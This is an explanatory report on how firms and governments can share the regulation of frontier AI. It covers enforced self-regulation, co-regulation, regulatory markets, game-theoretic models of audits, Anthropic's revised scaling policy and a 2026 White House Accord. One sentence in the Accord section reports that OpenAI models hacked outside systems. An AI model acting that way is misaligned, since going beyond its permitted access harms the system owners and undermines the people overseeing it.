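# Enforced self-regulation, co-regulation and regulatory markets for frontier AI

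## How firms and governments can divide the work of regulating

Rules for the most capable AI systems can come from governments, from the companies that build the systems, or from both. Governments and companies can share the work in at least three ways. In *enforced self-regulation*, each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is an offence. In *co-regulation*, a law sets the goals, and industry and a public authority write or enforce the rules together, as with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private regulators, and firms must buy oversight from one of them.

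Enforced self-regulation, co-regulation and regulatory markets are all meant to use what firms know without giving firms the final say on safety. It is unclear whether they prevent what this report calls mutual deferral, in which firms leave safety to the state while the state leaves it to firms.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any one time. Because the frontier moves, a law needs a firmer definition, so legislators set thresholds based on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), revenue or spending. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does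 so if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for how dangerous it is, so Schuett and colleagues treat such thresholds as a first filter.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's own written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A typical framework in 2024 described the capabilities that would call for extra safety measures and listed those measures. In it, the company also promised to test for the capabilities, and to pause development and deployment if it could not take the measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by then, and sixteen companies promised something similar at the AI summit in Seoul that year. Unless a law backs a framework, the company that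 wrote it is free to loosen it.

### Five tasks and who does them

Regulation involves at least five jobs: setting goals, writing rules detailed enough to follow, checking whether people follow them, punishing those who don't, and revising the rules when they stop working. On a motorway, the goal is safe travel and the detailed rule is a limit of 70 miles an hour. Cameras check drivers' speed, speeding drivers pay fines, and the government can change the limit later. Different bodies can do different jobs, and the forms of regulation differ mainly in who does which.

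| | Sets goals | Writes detailed rules | Checks | Punishes | Revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct state regulation** | Legislature | Legislature or agency | Agency | Agency or courts | Legislature or agency |
| **Pure self-regulation** | Firm or industry body | Firm or industry body | Firm or industry body | Firm or industry body, if anyone | Firm or industry body |
| **Enforced self-regulation** | State | Each firm, subject to state approval | Firm first, with state inspection behind it | State | Firm, with fresh state approval |
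| **Co-regulation** | State, by law | Usually industry and a public authority together | Either or both, depending on the scheme | Usually the public authority | Usually industry and the authority together |
| **Regulatory market** | State | Licensed private regulators | Private regulators check firms; the state audits the private regulators | Private regulators penalise firms; the state can suspend or revoke a licence | Private regulators revise their requirements; the state revises the outcomes |

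The last row follows the model that Hadfield and Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how such a market would treat frontier developers.

Real schemes do not fit neatly into a table, and scholars disagree on the labels. Hadfield and Clark use "enforced self-regulation" as another name for management-based regulation, in which a government requires or encourages firms to assess the risks of their business and write a plan for managing them. The government may or may not have to approve the plan. In the narrower sense, which comes from the criminologist John Braithwaite, the government must approve the plan, and a firm that breaks its own rules commits an offence. The difference matters because a firm is close to regulating itself if nobody else reads its plan.

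A regulatory market resembles performance-based regulation in that the government sets a result without prescribing the method. Under performance-based regulation, each firm works out how to reach the result. Hadfield and Clark would instead give that job to an outside company that answers to the government for its licence.

By their count, almost every Western approach to AI as of 2025 was management-based, whether mandatory, as in the EU, or voluntary, as in the United States and Britain. If that is right, governments have already left industry to write many of the detailed rules. The remaining disagreement is over how much governments should do themselves to approve those rules, check compliance and punish violations.

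### Why neither side can do it alone

The case against leaving all regulation to the state starts with what Hadfield and Clark call a *technical deficit*, the law's lack of detail about how AI systems must perform. Rules for older industries have this detail. Under Canada's toy regulations, a plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A developer who must make an AI system "fair" or "robust" has no comparable test. Fairness alone has many statistical measures, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

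One difficulty is that AI companies know more about their models than regulators do. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts frontier models with cars and medical devices. An agency can buy a car and crash-test it, and outside engineers can predict a good deal about it from published science. Companies use trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements to keep the details of frontier models private, academic researchers cannot afford to reproduce the models, and no established science predicts how they will behave. Outsiders can run some tests through the same interface that customers use, but Hadfield points out that they cannot see how often real users send a given kind of prompt and have difficulty telling whether the company has altered the model since the test.

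This problem is worse because legislatures move more slowly than AI companies, so a detailed requirement may be outdated by the time it takes effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 avoided this by requiring developers of very large models to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws and dangerous abilities in a system) without specifying which tests to run. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

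Governments can write precise rules for AI, and China has done so. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI services that requires one bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 it should not refuse. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5% of those in the second. Compliance is about as easy to check as whether a toy burns. But Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems remains unknown. The technical deficit is therefore better understood as not knowing which precise rules would make AI safer.

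Industry could supply the detail, either company by company or through private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but Hadfield and Clark doubt that this would cure even the technical deficit. ISO's standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess impacts against those objectives and keep records, but the business decides what counts as fair enough.

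Their deeper complaint is a *democratic deficit*. Deciding how much risk to accept, and in exchange for what, is a political choice, and a company or standards committee has no public mandate to make it. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The public has had trouble even reading the results: Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. (In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the public must have free access to European standards that EU law refers to as a way of showing compliance, which may change this in Europe.)

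Private standard-setting did not always raise this worry. In the nineteenth century, engineers agreed on standards for screw threads and steel rails, which few other people had reason to care about. Lives were at stake when the private Franklin Institute drew up safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, but the goal of preventing explosions was uncontroversial. Hadfield and Clark think AI standards are different in kind because they settle contested matters. Their main example is bias in automated decisions, which courts and regulators have long handled under discrimination law.

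That carries over somewhat less cleanly to the severe risks that frontier AI frameworks address. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen looks more like a boiler than a hiring tool, since almost everyone agrees on the outcome to avoid, but people still disagree about how much risk to accept. Hadfield gives a possible government goal for this case, which is that an AI model should not raise the chance of a non-state actor developing a bioweapon above its level with existing non-AI tools. Someone could reasonably want a stricter limit, or a laxer one in return for faster medical research. People whom voters can remove should choose the limit, while specialists design the test that shows whether a model exceeds it.

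The two deficits worsen each other. Hadfield argues that because governments know they cannot supply the technical requirements, they leave them to industry, which then also decides how much risk is acceptable.

A little suspicion is fair when a diagnosis leads so directly to its proponents' own remedy, but Schuett and colleagues, who are not proposing a regulatory market, agree that most of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies. They also make a simpler, financial argument against pure self-regulation. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. The damages could exceed what the developer is able to pay.

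### Principles and detailed rules

Whoever writes the requirements has to decide how exact to make them. A rule prescribes or forbids a specific act, such as a ban on driving faster than 70 miles an hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to work out how to meet it. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two.

Schuett and colleagues illustrate the choice with a duty to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The most abstract version would require only that companies use adequate methods for empirically testing the properties of their systems. A somewhat more specific version would name model evaluations and red-teaming, explain their purpose, and outline a testing regime: the types of capability to look for, a role for independent third parties, and a link between the results and the decision to release. The most specific version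 would prescribe the whole testing regime in detail.

They favour the abstract end for now, largely because of the difficulty of elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model may not readily show. Testers do this by giving the model software tools, rewording their prompts or training it further. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The best techniques can vary from one model to the next, and the people who know them usually work for the developer, so a protocol fixed by an agency could soon miss some of a model's abilities. That judgment was about the science of 2024, but it seems to have held up reasonably well, since Hadfield still describes red-teaming methods in 2026 as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting.

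Abstract requirements are harder to enforce than detailed rules. A camera can measure a car's speed, but deciding whether a company's testing was "adequate" takes expertise, time and argument about the particular case. Firms are also less certain what compliance requires, and some will do too little. Detailed rules, however, encourage firms to tick boxes or exploit loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which built diesel cars to pass the emissions test while polluting on the road.

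Their position has some tension. By their own criteria, firms whose interests diverge from the public's should face either specific rules or considerable oversight, and they believe frontier developers' interests do diverge. So they attach the conditions that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply the principles, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. They also want some duties to be specific from the start. Reporting is one, because agencies already know roughly what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

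They expect the rules to become more detailed as good practice becomes established. Regulation of nuclear power in the United States went the other way, from detailed requirements towards principles from the 1990s onwards, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. The comparison is limited because nuclear technology came out of the military, so the regulators began with more expertise than the industry, which is certainly not the case with AI.

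The more abstract the law is, the more of the detailed rules someone else has to write. Under enforced self-regulation, the firm writes them. Under co-regulation, a group formed jointly by industry and officials does, and in a regulatory market, a licensed private regulator does. In each case, a public body still has to judge work that it could not have done itself. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules themselves. This is plausible, just as a reader can spot a bad proof without being able to write a good one. They accept that anyone who rejects this assumption might prefer more detailed rules in the law.

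## Why each side may leave safety to the other

Regulators who can judge a company's safety work but could not have done it themselves have good reason to share the job with the company. Sharing it also risks mutual deferral, where each side leaves the work to the other. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps to explain when this will happen. The two games below use made-up numbers as illustrations, and only the comparisons between those numbers matter.

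### One check and two possible checkers

Suppose a new AI model needs a safety check, which either the firm or the state could do. One check is enough, and it costs whoever does it 20. If nobody checks, the firm and the state each lose 30. Each has to decide whether to check without knowing what the other will do.

| | State checks | State does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm checks** | Firm loses 20, state loses 20 | Firm loses 20, state loses 0 |
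| **Firm does nothing** | Firm loses 0, state loses 20 | Firm loses 30, state loses 30 |

If the firm expects the state to check the model, it saves 20 by doing nothing. If it expects the state to do nothing, it would rather pay 20 than lose 30. The state is in the same position. So either the firm does all the work or the state does, and the model is checked in both cases. Each outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

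The firm and the state each prefer the outcome in which the other does the checking, and nothing in the game determines which outcome occurs. Either can save itself 20 by convincing the other side that it won't do the checking itself.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random whether to check. The firm will do this only if checking and not checking cost it the same on average. Checking costs 20. Not checking costs 30 multiplied by the probability that the state does not check either, so that probability must be 20/30, or two-thirds. The same calculation applies to the state. Each side therefore checks one time in three, and the probability that nobody checks is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%.

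A firm on its own would always check, because it would lose 20 by checking and 30 by not checking. Adding a capable partner raises the chance that a model goes unchecked from zero to 44%. Neither side gains, because each still loses 20 on average, the same as if it checked every time.

The probabilities make more sense as a description of a company and a ministry that are guessing about each other and sometimes both guess wrong, since neither decides at random.

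Larger losses for the firm reduce the danger, but only by making the state check more often, even though the state has no more to lose than before. Suppose that a failure costs the firm 60 while the state's loss stays at 30. The firm will now risk doing nothing only if the probability that the state does nothing is at most 20/60, so in the new equilibrium the state checks two times in three. The firm still checks one time in three, because its rate depends on the state's losses, which have not changed. The chance that nobody checks falls to 2/9.

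### Audits and fines

In most real schemes the firm and the state have different jobs. The firm takes precautions, and the state audits the firm. Suppose that the firm saves 20 by neglecting a precaution but bears only 10 of the resulting harm, because the rest falls on other people. Neglect is then worth 10 to the firm if nobody finds out. An audit always uncovers neglect, and the fine is 40, so a firm that the state catches ends up 30 worse off than if it had taken care. An audit costs the state 4, and finding neglect is worth 40 to the state, since it can then act on the fault. (That 40 is separate from the fine, and the two match only by coincidence.)

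This game has no steady outcome. If the state always audits, the firm takes care. The state then has no reason to spend 4 on an audit, so it stops. Once it stops, the firm neglects the precaution, and the state has a reason to audit again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides vary what they do:

- The firm gains 10 from neglect and risks a fine of 40. These balance when the chance of an audit is 10/40, or 25%.
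- The state spends 4 on an audit and gains 40 if it finds neglect. These balance when the chance of neglect is 4/40, or 10%.

The firm's rate of neglect and the state's rate of auditing each depend only on the other side's costs and gains. If the legislature doubles the fine to 80, the state needs to audit only 12.5% of the time (10/80), but the firm still neglects precautions 10% of the time. With fewer audits, slightly more of that neglect goes undetected than before. Halving the cost of an audit would do much more to reduce neglect.

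| | Firm neglects | State audits | Neglect that nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| **Fine doubled to 80** | 10% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| **Audit cost halved to 2** | 5% | 25% | 3.75% |

The same holds for a wide class of such games. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved it for motorists and traffic police and then applied it to regulated industries. He thought that people who expected higher fines to cut speeding were treating the police as if, like the weather, they did not respond to what people do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

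A higher fine can still reduce neglect for a while. Firms take more care, but when inspectors find fewer problems, the agency moves its inspectors elsewhere and neglect rises again. Rewarding good behaviour has the same weakness. If the firm in the game had to bear 15 of the harm instead of 10, it would gain half as much from neglect, and the state would respond by halving its audits.

Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change what the monitor gains and loses. One way is to make audits cheaper. Another is to increase what the monitor gains from finding a violation, which in a regulatory market includes the rewards that private regulators earn.

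Audit costs are a particular worry with frontier AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies. If an audit in the game cost 20 instead of 4, the firm would neglect precautions half the time. If it cost more than 40, the state would never audit and the firm would always neglect precautions, however large the fine. This adds to Schuett and colleagues' case for expertise inside government, because expert auditors make audits cheaper.

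### Binding the state in advance

So far the state has decided case by case whether an audit is worth the money. If a law instead requires it to audit a random 26% of cases, neglecting precautions brings the firm 10 − (0.26 × 40) = −0.4 on average, so the firm stops doing it. The audits then find no neglect and cost the state an average of about 1 per case. Without the law, the firm would neglect precautions one time in ten, so the law is worth its cost if each instance of neglect harms the public by more than about 10.

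The higher fine now helps too. With a fine of 80, auditing 13% of cases is enough to keep the firm careful, which halves the cost of auditing. The higher fine failed before only because the state could respond by auditing less.

The hard part is holding the state to its promise. As Tsebelis points out, if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, drivers stop speeding and the police then want to patrol less. An agency that audits every year and never finds anything looks like a waste of money, even if the audits are why there is nothing to find. President Biden's reporting requirement for large models lasted about fifteen months, so an executive order is a weak commitment. A statute with its own budget would be stronger, though a legislature could repeal it.

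Besides the state's freedom to change its mind, the result rests on several assumptions:

- **The state gains nothing from the fine itself.** If the agency kept the money and valued it, doubling the fine would make audits more attractive, and neglect would fall.
- **Audits always find neglect.** If they found only half of it, neglect would double to 20% and the state would have to audit half the time. Given the difficulty of elicitation, this assumption is generous for frontier AI.
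- **Neglect pays.** A firm that bore 20 or more of the harm would take care without any audits. So might a firm that feared for its reputation, or whose engineers refused to cut the corner.
- **The game goes on long enough to settle down.** Tsebelis shows that the players need not be perfectly rational or know each other's payoffs. They can reach the same equilibrium by repeating whatever paid better last time. That is believable for thousands of drivers, but much less so for a handful of frontier developers, who may have few chances to learn from mistakes.

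Tsebelis's evidence is thin. He writes that researchers had established that more frequent enforcement reduces crime, but not that heavier penalties do. He quotes a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. That finding fits his theory, but it also fits a real deterrent effect that researchers could not yet measure. The game suggests that a large fine may achieve little unless something makes the state keep checking for violations, but it does not show that fines are useless.

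### Three questions for any design

These games suggest three questions to ask about any way of dividing safety work between firms and the state:

1. Does each task belong to a particular party?
2. Can others see when that party leaves it undone?
3. Does that party pay for leaving it undone?

In the first game, nobody had the job of checking, so each side could hope the other would do it. Giving the job to the firm helps, but the firm would still rather the state did it. It also helps if the state learns in time that the firm has not checked, because the state would then do the check itself, since 20 is less than 30. The model would be safe, but the firm would learn that it could always leave the work to the state. If the firm is charged more than 20 for failing to check, it does better by checking, no matter what it expects the state to do.

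These questions apply to the state as well as the firm. In the second game, the firm pays a fine when the state catches it, but the state faces no penalty when it stops auditing. Somebody also has to notice when the state stops, which is one reason Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, would give public-interest groups a role alongside the regulator and the firm.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

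In 2026, Anthropic changed one of the best-known promises in AI safety and gave the government's inaction as one of its reasons. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier AI framework it first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic repeated the commitment in October 2024, when it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

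The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take the measures in the second list to keep catastrophic risk low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

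The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It will delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its protections do not yet match those of its competitors at that level and it has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. Neither promise covers the case that people probably worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

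The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

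- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. That made it difficult to persuade anyone else to act.
- Some of the later safeguards may be beyond any single company. For example, a report from the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said that it would probably need help from the national security community.
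- Government action had been slow. Anthropic had hoped that, by the time models became more dangerous, it could work with governments on safeguards that it could not provide alone. Instead, it found an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which competitiveness and growth came first.

The US government's own statements support the last complaint. In the same month as the rewrite, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation to an AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of his speech. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, gives the administration's reasons more fully. They are that onerous regulations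 would hinder America's ability to lead in AI and that differing state laws would impose inconsistent and costly requirements, not that the companies already had safety under control.

Anthropic loosened its promise partly because the government and other developers were not doing the work, rather than because it expected the government to do it, so this was not quite mutual deferral. In the first game, the others' inaction would have been a reason to do more, because one check was enough. But Anthropic argues that some safeguards are of little use unless others adopt them too. Suppose, then, that the check works only if both sides contribute. A side that contributes alone loses 50 (its own 20, plus 30 from the failure), while a side that does nothing loses 30. There are now two stable outcomes. Either both sides contribute, or neither does and each can truthfully blame the other.

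Anthropic's argument is convincing for security against foreign intelligence services. It is less convincing for measures that a company can simply buy or build, and Anthropic says it introduced its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost. The argument about pausing is the hardest to judge, because it depends on a prediction about what competitors would do and Anthropic has a commercial interest in not pausing.

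Of the three questions, the new policy handles visibility best. Anthropic promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, to describe the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, and to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut significant material from the public version. But the policy now assigns the most demanding safeguards to "the industry", so no particular company is responsible for them. No one outside Anthropic penalises it for falling short, either. Its safety goals are "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress towards them.

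### The White House Accord

The government did take on some of the work later in the year. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from avoiding guardrails in order to beat China. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the agreement followed an alarming run of AI safety failures, including cases in which OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems.

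The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and will make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will confirm that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess whether it works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

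Both sides described the arrangement as a matter of company responsibility. The signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns public trust, and that they would keep to the controls whether or not a law required them. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the deal "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The Accord's text leaves open whether the controls will later become law.

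This comes closer to deferral than the February rewrite did, at least on the government's side, because officials could now cite the companies' promises as a reason to do less themselves. If the companies keep those promises, the models are checked, and the result resembles the first game's outcome in which the firm does all the work. The second game gives a reason to doubt that they will, because a firm that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes will neglect some precautions if it does not expect the state to check.

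The Accord assigns tasks fairly well within a company, since each layer has someone in charge of it, but it assigns far fewer outside the company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, and the companies will meet among themselves to agree on standards. This does not reduce the democratic deficit. Visibility is also limited, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the White House.

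The government has since added some dates. On 3 December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by the same day. The dates help because anyone can now notice if a company has no auditor in January. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and a real one would probably need legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that a few weeks earlier, a Democratic congresswoman was reworking her FRONTIER Act bill to require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

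## Rules written by the firm, approved and enforced by the state

Enforced self-regulation would let the state reject a company's safety rules and prosecute a company that breaks them, powers the White House Accord does not give it. John Braithwaite devised the model with industries such as mining and pharmaceuticals in mind. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), he argued that governments would never have enough inspectors to regulate business well on their own, and that trusting companies to regulate themselves was naive.

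### The model step by step

1. The government orders each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. A company that writes none could face a heavier penalty than one that breaks the rules it has.
2. A public agency approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first, and the legislature sets a minimum that the agency cannot waive.
3. The company sets up an internal compliance group to monitor its staff and recommend discipline. Government inspectors mostly audit this group, checking that it is independent and how often it catches and punishes anyone. They also make some spot checks of their own.
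4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
5. Breaking an approved rule is an offence.

Small companies could not afford a compliance group, so government inspectors would go on checking them directly.

The minimum in the second step limits what a company and an agency can agree. American coal miners at the time were three times as likely as British miners to die at work. Braithwaite suggested that a legislature could tell the mine safety agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year, and let each mining company propose how. The legislature could also forbid the agency from accepting current industry practice as good enough.

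The fourth step depends on keeping the group's routine reports inside the company, because staff who expected officials to read them would write them with public relations in mind. The drug industry had already persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of this. The company could keep the reports private only while it followed the group's advice. If managers refused to fix a violation or to discipline the people responsible, the director would have to report it.

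The state could punish a breach even if it did no harm. As precedent, Braithwaite cites a case against Chrysler, which had listed its cars' specifications to obtain a certificate under the Clean Air Act and then departed from some of them. Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal emissions limits, but the court upheld the penalties. This matters for severe risks from AI, because a regulator that had to wait for harm would act too late.

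### Why companies might police themselves better than the state could

Braithwaite and a colleague had interviewed over 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year, unannounced, and usually stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

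Company inspectors can also do things that officials cannot. One quality manager worried that his laboratory staff would dismiss a weak test result as a mistake and record the drug as full strength, so he slipped understrength samples into the batch to see who would notice. Another executive said employees were told to answer only the questions FDA inspectors asked, whereas the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

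Rules for a single company can be exact without being long. Most countries required company accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards, and prosecutors struggled because a company could always find an eminent accountant to defend what it had done. A detailed code covering banks, factories and corner shops alike would have been unworkable. Under Braithwaite's scheme, each company would write down its own accounting methods, and any departure from them would be an offence. This would ease the choice between principles and detailed rules, because the law could stay general while each company's own rules supplied the detail. Companies could also update their rules faster, because an agency could let one company try a better method without having to offer every other company the same exemption.

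The interviews include two accounts of firms leaving safety to the state. A senior executive of an international drug company in Australia said that if the company fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. An American executive said that when colleagues could not agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes let the FDA decide.

Braithwaite expected companies to take more responsibility for rules they had written themselves. He cites research in which people more readily accepted decisions they had helped make, and carried them out better. He concedes that a company would be less committed if the agency rejected its draft and insisted on rules the company liked less. The companies whose drafts are rejected are probably the ones whose commitment the public most needs.

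Fear of exposure might lead a company to comply even when its managers are not committed to compliance. Allied Chemical earned about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone, but its unlawful discharges into the James River in Virginia eventually cost it almost $30 million. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have acted if a compliance group had told top managers about the violations and threatened to report them.

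This is suggestive evidence rather than a test. Many of the interviews were confidential, and the best compliance groups belonged to the more reputable drug companies. No country had tried the whole scheme, although several industries already used parts of it. American mining companies, for example, wrote plans for supporting their mine roofs, and officials approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking a rule written by a company and ratified by the government.

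### The weaknesses that Braithwaite concedes

Braithwaite discusses nine objections to his model. The one he has the least to say against, which probably matters most for AI, is that companies would write rules to help them evade the spirit of the law. Their lawyers would spend longer on the wording than any official could, and some provisions would get past the agency. Braithwaite admits there is "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies find ways around every kind of law. He suspects that short, specific rules would be no easier to evade than long, general ones, but thinks only evidence could settle it. Frontier developers would have a bigger advantage than mining companies did, because officials know much less about the technology.

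Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the compliance group's independence. He proposed that the group's own head, not the managers it monitors, decide its members' pay and promotion, and that the head report to the chief executive or a committee of the board. In some drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality director, and had to do it in writing, which few presidents would risk for one batch. Managers could still punish the group with bad offices and refused travel requests, so he thought no safeguard could be complete. His main answer was that he had seen many such groups win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first. A president deciding whether to delay a frontier model has far more at stake than one batch of pills, so the comparison with drug companies is probably too favorable to AI companies.

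The agency would also have to approve many rules. Officials told Braithwaite that most mine plans took only a couple of working days to approve, and that about 90% of dust-control plans were standard questionnaires that the company had filled in. An innovative plan could take thirty days. He guessed that routine approvals by junior staff would cost less than writing general rules, but conceded he might be wrong. The handful of frontier developers would submit a manageable number of plans, but nearly all would be innovative, and junior staff with a checklist could not judge them.

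Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, might become easier because national campaigners who would fight a weak national standard are unlikely to notice a weak permit for one factory. Braithwaite replied that local people sometimes care more, and that protests by miners had made the agency reverse its approval of some roof plans. He wanted non-negotiable national limits where local deals would be too dangerous, as with coal dust. The case for such limits is stronger for frontier models, because they have no local community around them and most of the people they might harm have no particular connection with the developer. However, a developer's employees might sometimes protest as the miners did.

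He dealt with the other five objections more briefly:

- Getting rules approved would cost companies time and paperwork. He thought they would save as much by following one rulebook instead of two.
- Courts might refuse to treat private rules as law. American courts were already enforcing some, as the Vanhoose case showed.
- Different rules for different companies might make the law seem arbitrary. He answered that agencies must insist on the important absolute standards, and that more convictions would strengthen the law's moral force.
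- Companies would gain more power over their employees. They already disciplined staff under their own policies, he replied, and an elected government would now be able to veto those policies.
- Managers often cannot make their own staff obey, even over wearing a safety helmet. Company rules with the force of law would give them more authority.

### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite's article left open how severe the penalties should be and said little about when to use them. Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite addressed when to use them. An agency that punishes every fault spends its time in court and turns well-meaning managers against it, while one that never punishes invites cheating. Their solution is an *enforcement pyramid*. The agency starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then moves up to civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's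 licence and finally permanent loss of it. When the company starts to cooperate, the agency moves back down.

The agency needs the middle steps of the pyramid because firms don't believe a threat that is out of proportion to the offence. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the stations know this. Ayres and Braithwaite also expected agencies with very severe sanctions in reserve, at the top of the pyramid, to settle more cases by persuasion. An Australian study of 96 agencies found a group that almost never used their enormous powers, but its data could not show whether those agencies regulated better than the rest.

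A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Governments begin with self-regulation and move to enforced self-regulation if that fails. They then turn to detailed state rules, first with punishment at the agency's discretion and finally with automatic punishment. Enforced self-regulation is therefore a warning to an industry that has misused its freedom, and the industry can avoid the stricter stages by making it work.

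The reasoning behind the first pyramid comes partly from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz imagined a firm that can either cooperate on pollution or evade the rules, and an agency that can either be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his illustrative figures, in tons of sulphur removed and annual cost to the firm:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
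|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

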